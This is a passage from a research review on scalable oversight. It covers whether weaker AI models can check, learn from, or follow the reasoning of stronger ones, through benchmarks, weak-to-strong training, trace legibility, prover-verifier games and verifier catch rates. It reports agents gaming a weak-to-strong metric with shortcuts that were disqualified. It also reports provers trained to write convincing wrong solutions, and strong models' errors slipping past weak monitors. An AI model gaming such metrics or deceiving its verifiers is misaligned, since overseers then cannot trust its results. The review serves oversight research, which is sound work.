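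Correcting the labels has little effect on the effort rankings. The order of the six builders stays the same in the high-effort panel, and in the low-effort panel only the top two, which were practically tied, change places. This is partly expected, because relabelling doesn't change how many bytes a finder read. It changes only which runs count as fully correct, and most runs already counted. Stable rankings also don't show that the reading was necessary, since a finder that already knows the answer may still open the files, and those bytes count as inspection effort.

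An audit of the files and code that finders cited provides more direct evidence. Of 72 correct answers that Lin sampled, 65 cited evidence that supported the answer and ruled out the alternatives. But 23 of those 65 concern pairs that later lost their label, so the audit had accepted evidence for design choices that the program did not clearly implement. The support for the other 42 answers passed both checks.

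Good citations can't show how a finder reached its answer, since it may have guessed first and then looked for a file to cite. They also don't guarantee that it understood the code. In the free-text check, finders with access to the code gave ten wrong answers, and all ten cited files that contained the relevant code.

### Do stronger finders recover more?

The finders' scores are close together. The table gives each finder's accuracy with the code on all questions, followed in brackets by the difference in percentage points from its own question-only baseline.

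| Finder | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% (+2.5) | 98.7% (+0.9) |
| Opus 4.7 | 97.1% (−2.9) | 97.9% (−2.1) |
| MiMo 2.5 | 96.8% (+1.7) | 96.8% (+2.8) |
| MiMo 2.5 Pro | 96.7% (+5.0) | 96.7% (+12.9) |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.9% (−4.1) | 96.5% (−3.5) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.1% (−5.9) | 95.2% (−2.1) |

GPT-5.4-mini scored within five points of the best finder, but that isn't enough to conclude that weak finders are nearly as good as strong ones. Five points is only one or two questions out of 30, and the ranking doesn't follow the models' product tiers. Sonnet 4.6 scored above Opus 4.7, the higher-tier model from the same company. No model did better at high reasoning effort than at low effort.

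GPT-5.4-mini's lower score is also hard to interpret. At high effort, it answered essentially every question correctly without the code, so a lack of general knowledge can't explain the 6% it got wrong with the code. It may have misread the programs, or it may have read them correctly and reported departures from the specification. The accuracy figures can't distinguish these cases, and in the second it would be a better inspector than its score suggests.

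MiMo 2.5 Pro at low effort is the only finder with much room to improve. It scored about 84% without the code and 96.7% with it, which suggests that reading the code can make up for missing knowledge. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single configuration with at most six question-only runs.

The narrow spread is weak evidence that a large gap in capability would do little harm. A difference in the ability to inspect code would show up only on questions that require reading the code, and this test has few of them. It also has no finder as weak as Llama-3.1-8B, the small model that accepted all nine faulty Django patches.

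### Adjusting for what the finder already knew

One way to make recovery rates more informative is to measure how much of the available improvement the finder achieved:

$$\text{baseline-adjusted recovery} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score without the work, and the ceiling is the score with the specification. A value of 0 means access to the work added nothing, and 1 means it was as useful as the specification. Lin doesn't report this measure, but the published figures allow a rough calculation.

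| Test | Floor | Score | Ceiling | Adjusted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, all 30 questions | 97.2% | 96.7% | 99.9% | −0.15 |
| Multiple choice, the eight questions | 100% | 100% | 100% | undefined (0/0) |
| Free text, the eight questions | 27.1% | 79.2% | 100% (assumed) | 0.71 |

The first value, −0.15, is the matched difference of −0.4 divided by the matched difference of 2.7, so it differs slightly from what the rounded scores in the row would give. Dividing the ends of the interval for −0.4 by 2.7 gives a range from −1.2 to +1.0, and even that ignores the uncertainty in the 2.7. The result is therefore compatible with the code being as useful as the specification.

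The free-text value is more informative because its floor is low, but its ceiling is assumed. Lin didn't give finders the specification in the free-text check, and they might have made mistakes even with it. If the true ceiling were 90%, adjusted recovery would be 0.83. The later audit also removed the labels from three of the eight program-question pairs. Without those pairs, the finders got 28 of 30 right with the code and 9 of 30 without it, for an adjusted recovery of 0.90.

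The floor should come from the same finder whenever possible. MiMo 2.5 Pro at low effort, with a floor of about 84% and a ceiling of 99.9%, has an adjusted recovery of about 0.8 even on the multiple-choice test, which is not visible in the average over all finders.

A raw score can be more appropriate to report than an adjusted one for someone who only wants correct answers, since they may not care whether the answers come from the code or from general knowledge. But an overseer usually needs a finder to notice unusual designs, and a raw score of 97% is poor evidence that it would.

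### Recovery in training on weak labels

A similar ratio has been in use since 2023 for a different kind of recovery, in weak-to-strong generalization, where the weak model helps to train the strong one and doesn't inspect its work. Burns and colleagues measure how much of the strong model's ability this training brings out:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

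If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels and 90% after training on true labels, the performance gap recovered is 0.5. Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when they trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a training term that rewarded the strong model for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Plain training on weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

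AI agents have since found methods that do much better on this measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak model and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong one, on data about which chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But one of the agents' methods produced no significant improvement in a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system.

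A high value on this measure doesn't prove that the weak labels helped, just as a high recovery rate doesn't prove that inspection helped. On the mathematics data, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. On the coding data, an agent ran the programs against tests to see which were correct. Anthropic disqualified these entries.

Even without such shortcuts, the choice of floor can make weak labels look useful when they aren't. The floor is the weak model's score, but the strong model may already do better than that before training. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 35.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, before training and 35.4% after training on a much smaller model's reasoning. The recovery rate is still 40%, because it is measured from the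 small model's score of 25.8%.

These ratios become unstable when the gap between the floor and the ceiling is small. In the same results, another pair of models had a gap of only 2.5 points on GPQA, and the ratio was 240% with one training method and 300% with another. Build-and-Find's multiple-choice test has almost the same gap, 2.7 points, so an adjusted score from it should be reported with the floor and ceiling.

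## Can a weaker model reach the answer from a stronger model's reasoning or summary?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read this text, called a reasoning trace, as well as the finished work. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how much a trace helps a weaker model. They gave the weaker model longer and longer beginnings of a trace and asked it to finish the problem each time. Their measure, transfer utility, is high when the weaker model can reach the right answer from an early part of the trace.

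Twelve open reasoning models each attempted 7,033 problems, producing 84,396 traces. The problems were 5,000 competition questions from the MATH collection, 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and 1,585 logic puzzles from the LSAT, an American law school admissions test. The two models that read these traces were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion. The study left out models such as GPT-5 because their providers show users only a summary of the reasoning.

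A script split each trace into sentences and gave the reader the first three, then the first six, and so on up to the whole trace. Each time, the reader continued the text for up to 1,024 tokens. The main scores use only traces that ended in the right answer.

### Two scores and an example

The main score, which I will call the transfer score, is the reader's accuracy averaged over the length of the trace. Let $\mu(x)$ be the share of problems that the reader gets right after seeing the first $x$ percent of each trace, where $X$ is the set of points 2, 4, …, 100:

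$$\text{transfer score} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x)$$

A second score measures how evenly the help is spread over the trace. For each trace, find the point at which the reader first gives the right answer, and let $h(x)$ be the share of traces for which this happens at $x$:

$$\text{evenness} = \frac{-\sum_{x \in X} h(x)\log h(x)}{\log |X|}$$

Evenness is 1 if the first right answers are spread equally over all the points, and 0 if they all come at the same point. The measure excludes traces from which the reader never gets the right answer.

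Here is an invented example with ten problems and only five points. Once the reader gets a problem right, it stays right.

| Strong model | Reader's accuracy after 20 / 40 / 60 / 80 / 100% of the trace | Transfer score | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 / 40 / 60 / 80 / 100% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| B | 10 / 10 / 10 / 20 / 100% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 90 / 90 / 100 / 100 / 100% | 0.96 | 0.20 |

The reader always succeeds with the complete trace, so testing only complete traces could not distinguish the three models. With B's traces, the reader mostly succeeds only at the end, perhaps because B skips steps. C has the best transfer score, but its traces may state the answer at the start, or the reader may have been able to solve the problems without them.

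As with Build-and-Find, the transfer score therefore needs a baseline. It doesn't subtract one, but Roytburg and colleagues report how the readers did without help. Phi-3-Mini alone got 21% of MATH, 27% of GPQA and 20% of LSAT questions right, and its average transfer scores were 0.53, 0.57 and 0.51. The traces clearly helped, though probably by less than these differences, because the transfer scores cover only problems that the strong model solved, which are likely to be easier.

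### The share of a trace as a measure of effort

One minus the transfer score is roughly the average share of a trace the reader needs, counting the whole trace when the reader never succeeds. For example, if the reader first succeeds after 40% of a trace and stays right, that trace contributes 0.60 to the transfer score.

This share is relative to the length of the trace, so it can rank models in the opposite order from a count of bytes or tokens. On MATH, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote 581 tokens on average and had a transfer score of 0.347. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B wrote 4,471 tokens and scored 0.577. The reader needed about 65% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces and 42% of OpenReasoning-32B's. Multiplying these shares by the average lengths gives a rough estimate of 380 tokens for GPT-OSS-120B and 1,900 for OpenReasoning-32B, so the reader needed about five times as much text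 from the model with the better score.

The share also understates how much an overseer would have to read. The experimenters have the answer key, so they can see when the reader first gets the problem right, but an overseer without the key wouldn't know when to stop. The share also doesn't count the reader's own reasoning after the trace breaks off, just as a count of novel bytes leaves out what a finder does after reading a file.

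### Do stronger models write more useful reasoning?

The table shows six of the twelve models on MATH. The last column leaves out every beginning in which a detector found the answer already stated.

| Strong model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Transfer score | Transfer score without stated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 0.347 | 0.299 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 0.600 | 0.431 |
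| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 0.549 | 0.507 |
| Magistral-Small | 85% | 684 | 0.342 | 0.346 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 81% | 4,471 | 0.577 | 0.580 |
| QwQ-32B | 40% | 1,311 | 0.528 | 0.554 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model across the three datasets but ranked 11th out of 12 on transfer. Across the 36 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer score was −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length.

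I consider this weak evidence that more capable models write reasoning that is harder to use. The narrow 95% interval, −0.42 to −0.36, comes from resampling the traces but not the twelve models, so it is of little use for predicting how other models would do. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are also clear exceptions, as they tied for third in accuracy and came first and third on transfer.

The 8,192-token output limit may also have contributed. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on GPQA and got only 29% of the questions right, so it probably hit the limit on many of them. That would make a model with long, useful traces look less capable than it is.

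Trace length matters more than accuracy for the transfer score, and its correlation with the score was +0.68. A long trace may help a weaker model by including steps that a short one skips. But it may also include checking done after the problem is essentially solved, and the weaker model then gets credit over the whole rest of the trace.

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether the score measures anything besides length by removing the part that length predicts and ranking the models again. The new ranking correlated strongly with the old one on LSAT (0.80) but much less on MATH (0.41) and GPQA (0.44). On those two datasets, with only twelve models, it's hard to be confident that the ranking reflects much more than length.

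As readers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B ranked the strong models in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.90.

### Is the reader just copying the answer?

A trace can mention the answer long before it ends, and a reader that copies that answer would score well without following the reasoning. The answer first appeared nearly 90% of the way through the typical trace, but 10% to 16% of traces mentioned it in the first half, depending on the dataset.

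Leaving out the beginnings that contained the answer changed the ranking only moderately. The correlation with the original ranking was 0.87 on MATH, 0.61 on GPQA and 0.92 on LSAT. The main exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which fell from first place to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. Much of its apparent legibility seems to come from stating the answer early. OpenReasoning-32B came first on all three datasets without these beginnings. The detector used to find stated answers missed about a quarter of them in a hand-labelled MATH sample, so some copying probably remains in the adjusted scores.

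Models with high transfer scores on correct traces also tended to have high scores on traces that end in a wrong answer, with correlations of 0.78 on MATH, 0.81 on GPQA and 0.64 on LSAT. This suggests that readers were not mostly copying, since copying should have made the models with the most helpful correct traces do the most harm when they were wrong.

A trace can count as wrong even if most of its reasoning is sound, which makes this result less decisive. QwQ-32B had the highest score on wrong MATH traces, but it failed 60% of the MATH problems, far more than any other model. Some of those traces may have been nearly complete solutions that never produced a readable answer.

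Wrong traces did mislead the readers overall. Phi-3-Mini's average score on MATH fell from 0.53 with correct traces to 0.19 with wrong ones, and Llama-3.2-1B's fell from 0.36 to 0.07. Both readers scored lower with wrong traces than with no trace, although the problems behind the wrong traces were probably harder. Copying can't explain most of the ranking, but a weak reader does tend to repeat a strong model's mistakes.

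### Does useful reasoning make errors easier to spot?

An overseer needs to notice those mistakes, so Roytburg and colleagues gave weak models complete traces, some right and some wrong, and asked whether the reasoning was correct. Some of the wrong traces had natural errors and came from problems that most of the strong models had failed. The others had injected errors, which Gemini 2.5 Pro created by putting a mistake into a correct trace and carrying it through to a wrong answer.

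The table gives Phi-3-Mini's results. F1 combines the catch rate with precision, the share of rejected traces that are wrong. The correlations show whether its F1 was higher on traces from models with higher transfer scores.

| Dataset and errors | Balanced accuracy | Correlation of transfer score with F1 | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, injected | 87% | +0.85 | +0.75 |
| MATH, natural | 79% | +0.81 | +0.58 |
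| LSAT, injected | 65% | +0.66 | +0.48 |
| LSAT, natural | 83% | +0.59 | +0.08 |
| GPQA, injected | 57% | +0.06 | −0.17 |
| GPQA, natural | 54% | −0.71 | −0.44 |

On MATH, the link between legibility and error detection is strong for Phi-3-Mini, which caught 73% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's natural errors and 81% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The link is less consistent for the other two reviewers. For OLMo-3-7B, which is somewhat larger than Phi-3-Mini, the correlation between legibility and F1 was 0.84 on injected errors and 0.14 on natural ones. For Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation was negative on injected errors, but that model did worse than random guessing, so its result is weak evidence about legibility.

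On LSAT with injected errors, a higher transfer score went with better precision, meaning that Phi-3-Mini's rejections were more often correct (a correlation of 0.82, or 0.73 after controlling for length). It did not go with a higher catch rate.

On GPQA, no positive link remained after controlling for length. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge. A reviewer can check a line of algebra from the page alone, but it needs to know some chemistry to check a claim about how a molecule reacts. Phi-3-Mini's unaided accuracy is consistent with this explanation. It scores 27% on GPQA, about what guessing among four options would give, and 21% on MATH, which has no options to guess from and so requires some ability.

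The same model still reached the right answer on GPQA more than half the time when it had part of a correct trace. It could use the facts in the trace without being able to tell whether they were true, which is dangerous when they are wrong. Phi-3-Mini caught none of Kimi-K2-Thinking's natural errors on GPQA and 2.5% of DeepSeek-R1's, even though correct traces from these two models were among the most helpful to it. It caught 35% of the errors by GPT-OSS-20B, whose traces were less helpful.

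Missing knowledge probably isn't the only cause, since GPQA traces also tend to be much longer than MATH traces. Giving the reviewer a reliable reference for the relevant facts would test the effect of missing knowledge more directly. If the reviewer's catch rate stayed low, something else would have to explain it.

### Reading a summary instead

Reading a whole trace may be impractical, so a strong model can write a short summary for the weaker one. One experiment tested this with 48 invented languages. The strong model received 100 example translations into English, worked out the grammar, and described it in a summary with a token cap. The weaker model used the summary to translate 40 new phrases. Every model also had a glossary, so the summary only had to convey grammar.

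The summary writers were Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and the main reader was Gemma-3-12B. Its translation accuracy depended on what it received:

| What Gemma-3-12B received, besides the glossary | Translation accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 100 examples | 40% |
| Opus 4.8's summary, capped at 150 tokens | 43% |
| Both | 50% |

A 150-token summary was therefore about as useful as all 100 examples, which would total roughly 2,000 tokens if we guess 20 per example. The benefit came from the summary's content, because a summary of a different language was no better than the glossary alone, and neither was one that Gemma-3-12B wrote for itself.

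Doing the task well did not make a model equally good at explaining it. With all 100 examples, Sonnet 4.6 translated 93% of the phrases correctly and Opus 4.8 translated 99%. But Sonnet's best summary helped the reader only about as much as 15 examples, and Haiku's helped less than 10 examples would. In one language with object-subject-verb order, Sonnet's summary put the verb second, a mistake that a reader with only the summary could not detect.

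Gemma's accuracy peaked when summaries were capped at 150 tokens for Opus and 200 for the other two models, then fell by 4 to 8 percentage points at longer lengths. Opus's 150-token summary was more useful than the complete list of true grammar rules. Its wording seems to have made the rules easier to apply. Leaving out confusing exceptions doesn't explain the advantage, since the summary also beat a list cut down to the rules it covered.

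The experiment also tested verification by showing the reader a translation that was either correct or broke a single grammar rule, and asking which it was. Gemma-3-12B reached 77% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and levelled off at a cap of about 300 tokens. None of the summaries helped Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, translate better than it did with the glossary alone, but Opus's 150-token summary raised its accuracy at judging translations from 51% to 64%.

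This is a fairly clear example of a model that can check what it can't produce, though 64% is far too low to rely on. The grammar also made checking unusually easy, because a reader can compare a phrase with each rule in turn. The wrong translations were written for the test, so they may differ from the mistakes a strong model would make.

The design assumes that the summary writer is honest. When the experimenters gave half of the examples a wrong word order, Opus often declined to state a rule, while Sonnet still stated one. If a writer can mislead its reader by being overconfident, one trying to deceive could presumably mislead it much more.

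### Training models to be easy to check

Ordinary training may do little to encourage reasoning that weaker models can use. Roytburg and colleagues found that scores from reward models, which are used to rate outputs during training, were almost unrelated to transfer utility on problems that all twelve strong models had solved.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained for legibility directly, building on a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers and two models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. Training alternates between two steps:

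1. The smaller model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The larger model, the prover, learns to write solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

The sneaky role stops the verifier from accepting solutions just because they look well written. In the ideal outcome, the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts every one, while no prover of the same type can make it accept a wrong one.

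As training progressed, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only a model had served as the verifier, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore produces clearer explanations and, as a by-product, a model that is better at fooling people.

The prover trained for legibility also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, about 60% compared with 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

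Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only for correctness, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer. Llama-2-7b-chat served as solver and translator, and the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. Accuracy on the test problems was 57.0% for the solver, 56.9% after translation, and 22.3% for a single prover trained by a method similar to the original prover-verifier game.

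That comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. The translator had a finished solution to work from, while the single prover had to write a checkable proof without any reasoning beforehand. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the single prover's low accuracy. They also didn't test whether people find the translated solutions easier to check. They observed only that the solutions became shorter and more structured during training.

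## How well can a weaker model tell a stronger model's right answers from its wrong ones?

In the simplest test of verification, a model (the verifier) judges whether one finished solution to a problem is correct. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues ran this test on a large enough scale to separate three influences on the verdict: problem difficulty, the strength of the model that wrote the solution (the generator), and the strength of the verifier.

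The study used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model checked solutions from all 15, including its own. The test set had 2,347 mathematics problems (from grade-school exercises to competition questions), 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions, and 901 reasoning questions (on logic, short passages and graduate-level science). For each problem, the verifiers judged eight of each model's 64 attempts, four right and four wrong where there were enough of each, and wrote an explanation before each verdict. The study measured a problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average success rate on it.

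### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics solutions, it caught 68% of the wrong ones by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B has fewer parameters than Qwen2.5-72B but is the stronger model by success rate. On one group of hard mathematics problems, it succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen2.5-72B.

Verifiers rarely rejected correct solutions, especially those from strong generators. But even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution from Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy would be only 58.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

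The same decline appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly every verifier, including the strong ones. It was less steep when two Qwen3 models reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Since a strong model's errors are harder to catch even for equally strong verifiers, the gap in ability between verifier and generator can't be the whole cause.

Strong models fail mostly on hard problems, so the decline in catch rates could come from the difficulty of the problems rather than from the solutions. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues compared catch rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, using one wrong solution from each generator for each problem.

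The kind of error seems to matter more. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to search 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. These flaws were rarer in solutions from stronger models. In the solutions the researchers read closely, strong models overlooked something early, such as one of the possible cases, and then reasoned consistently from there, so the later steps looked fine.

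Errors in the answer keys may also contribute to the fall from 68% to 17%, though they probably account for only part of it. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 problems have a wrong key. If a weak model is marked wrong on 500 problems, at most 10 of those answers, or 2%, are actually right. If a strong model is marked wrong on only 50, the same 10 may be among them, or 20%, and a perfect verifier would then appear to miss a fifth of the model's errors. Comparing only problems that every generator got wrong doesn't remove this effect, because a wrong key makes every generator look wrong.

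Filtering a strong model's answers improves their accuracy little if the verifier misses most of the errors. When GPT-4o filtered solutions to 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, because GPT-4o removed more of the smaller model's errors. For the strongest generators in mathematics, filtering raised the share of right answers by about 10 percentage points at best. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, was nearly as useful a filter for these generators because neither model helped much.

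### When does a better verifier help?

Overall, models that solve more problems are also better verifiers. The relationship is strongest on medium-difficulty problems, where the correlation between a model's success rate and its balanced accuracy as a verifier is above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, where 10% to 30% of attempts succeed, balanced accuracy levels off at around 65%, and in the other two subject areas stronger verifiers are barely better than weak ones.

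A model that can solve a problem can still miss an error in another model's solution. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their accuracy as verifiers differs by about 10 points.

Solutions to hard problems are difficult to verify partly because verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are checking. If their own answer is wrong, they reject a correct solution. This explains why the false-alarm rate rises with difficulty, while the catch rate shows no consistent trend. In a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts on hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own attempt at the problem in 39% of the false alarms.

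This strategy can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one. It rejects every correct solution because the answers don't match. A wrong solution has one of the two wrong answers, which matches the verifier's about half the time, so the catch rate is 50%. Balanced accuracy is then 25%. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason verifiers scored below 50% on the hardest reasoning questions, some of which have only three options.

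### Checking olympiad proofs step by step

Comparing final answers does little to verify a solution when the problem asks for a proof. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 recent mathematical olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. After removing unsuitable responses, they had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total.

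Labelling the steps took more than 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They accepted a step only if its calculations were right, its conclusion followed, and any theorem it used applied. A step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong even if its own logic was sound. The first grading averaged 90 minutes per solution, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators marked 780 steps as wrong, and the published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were right throughout.

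The table shows eight of the 29 verifiers. A verifier rejects a solution if it rejects any of its steps.

| Verifier | Catch rate, steps | False-alarm rate, steps | Catch rate, solutions | False-alarm rate, solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% | 94% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% | 91% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62% | 5% | 80% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57% | 7% | 77% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% | 59% | 2% |
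| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 7% | 58% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% | 2% | 16% | 2% |

The weakest verifiers fail by accepting almost everything. Their false-alarm rates look excellent for the same reason that their catch rates are terrible.

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, has the most encouraging result in the table for weak oversight. It rejected 77% of the flawed solutions by three leading models of the time and only 10% of the correct ones. But a verifier can reject a flawed solution because of a step that was fine. When asked for the first wrong step, GPT-OSS-20B identified it in only 40% of the flawed solutions, compared with 63% for GPT-5. An overseer who wants to send work back with an explanation needs to be able to locate the error.

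Longer reasoning improved GPT-OSS-20B's ability to check steps more than repeated votes did. Pandit and colleagues use a score that combines the catch rate with the share of correct steps accepted, and is low if either is low. The model's score rose from 60 at low reasoning effort to 71 at high effort. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort attempts barely changed the low-effort score.

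### Is verifying easier than solving?

For each problem, Pandit and colleagues also compared a model's solve rate (the share of its steps that were correct) with its verification rate (the share of steps it judged the same way as the annotators). The verification rate was higher on nearly every problem, which makes them somewhat optimistic that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the models they check.

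Each model checked only its own solutions, so the comparison doesn't test whether a weaker model can judge a stronger model's answers. It does show that GPT-5 is better at judging steps than at writing correct ones.

The bar is also low. Let $s$ be the solve rate, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Then

$$\text{verification rate} = s(1-f) + (1-s)c$$

A verifier that accepts every step has $c = f = 0$, so its verification rate equals the solve rate even though it checks nothing. Catching even a few errors raises the rate if there are few false alarms. With Claude Sonnet 4's overall catch rate of 44% and false-alarm rate of 2.5%, a solution with half of its steps correct gets a verification rate of 71%, although the verifier misses more than half of the wrong steps.

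The results for each pair of models give better evidence about weaker verifiers. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, was poor at finding errors in the other two models' solutions. All three verifiers caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. This matches the pattern in *Variation in Verification*, and it doesn't depend on an answer key because experts labelled the steps.

There is no such breakdown for the smaller verifiers. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of the 200 solutions and got only four completely right, so it wrote about 43% of the flawed solutions. GPT-OSS-20B's 77% may therefore depend heavily on the errors that were easiest to catch.

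Newer models have overtaken those in both studies. OpenAI's current frontier model is GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A current model would probably catch far more of the errors in these studies than GPT-4o or GPT-5 did, so the individual scores are a poor guide to what verifiers can do now. The finding that verifiers catch a smaller share of errors from stronger generators is more likely to last, because it depends on how the models compare with each other, and generators have improved along with verifiers. But neither study shows how steeply that share falls among today's models.

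### Does the verifier need to be much stronger?

A verifier can also provide evidence about an answer without judging it right or wrong. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read a question and the first model's answer, and measured how unlikely the answer was according to the second model. In their example, Llama-3-8B answers 1942 when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, which suggests the answer is wrong.

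Their main signal is the second model's perplexity on the answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens, where $p_t$ is the probability that the second model gives to token $t$ after reading everything before it,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

A one-token answer with a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2, and one with a probability of 1% has a perplexity of 100. A second signal, entropy, measures how uncertain the verifier is at each position, regardless of which token the answer contains there. Both signals take little compute because the verifier processes the text once and generates none.

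Gorbett and Jana tested pairs from seven models with at most 8 billion parameters. They scored each signal by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, the verifier's perplexity averaged 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the first model's uncertainty about its own answer. On grade-school mathematics, the figures were 0.62 and 0.58. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the first model's own uncertainty did about as well as the verifier's signals.

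The capability gap between two models, measured as the difference in their test accuracy, was more strongly correlated with the quality of the perplexity signal on TriviaQA than on MMLU. On MMLU, the correlation was only +0.12, and the signal scored 0.90 for one of the best pairs, Qwen2.5-7B checking OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another family. On TriviaQA, the correlation was +0.63, and the signal averaged 0.78 for pairs with a large gap and 0.59 for pairs with a small one.

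A plausible reason is that MMLU provides answer options, and models from different families tend to be confidently wrong about different questions, so a second model may doubt the wrong option even if it isn't much better overall. A trivia question has no options, so the verifier needs to know the fact, and a model of similar ability often has the same gaps in its knowledge. Each correlation is based on only a dozen or so pairs, many of which share a model, so the gap could still have a moderate effect on MMLU.

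In every pair, the verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked. The MMLU result therefore shows that a verifier doesn't need to be *much* stronger, but not that a weaker one would work. The only hint about weaker verifiers comes from Qwen2.5-7B checking Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, where their accuracy differed by one percentage point. The perplexity signal scored 0.42 there, worse than guessing.

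More direct ways of using the verifier gave mixed results. Asking it whether the answer was true scored close to 0.5 on MMLU and TriviaQA. Having it answer the question itself and checking whether the two answers matched scored 0.90 on grade-school mathematics, far better than perplexity. However, this takes more compute and means solving the problem again.

### When both models make the same mistake

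Comparing two models' answers reveals mistakes only if the models fail on different questions. Suppose model A answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Model B checks A by answering the same questions, getting 80 right, and rejecting each of A's answers that differs from its own. The table shows two ways B's 20 mistakes could overlap with A's 10.

| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
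|---|---|---|
| A wrong, B right (error caught) | 8 | 2 |
| A wrong, B wrong (error missed) | 2 | 8 |
| A right, B wrong (false alarm) | 18 | 12 |
| A right, B right (accepted) | 72 | 78 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 97% | 91% |

B is equally accurate in both columns, but when the models share mistakes, the accepted answers are barely better than A's answers before checking. An overseer without an answer key could easily think the checking works better in this case, because the models agree more often (86 times instead of 74) and B raises fewer false alarms.

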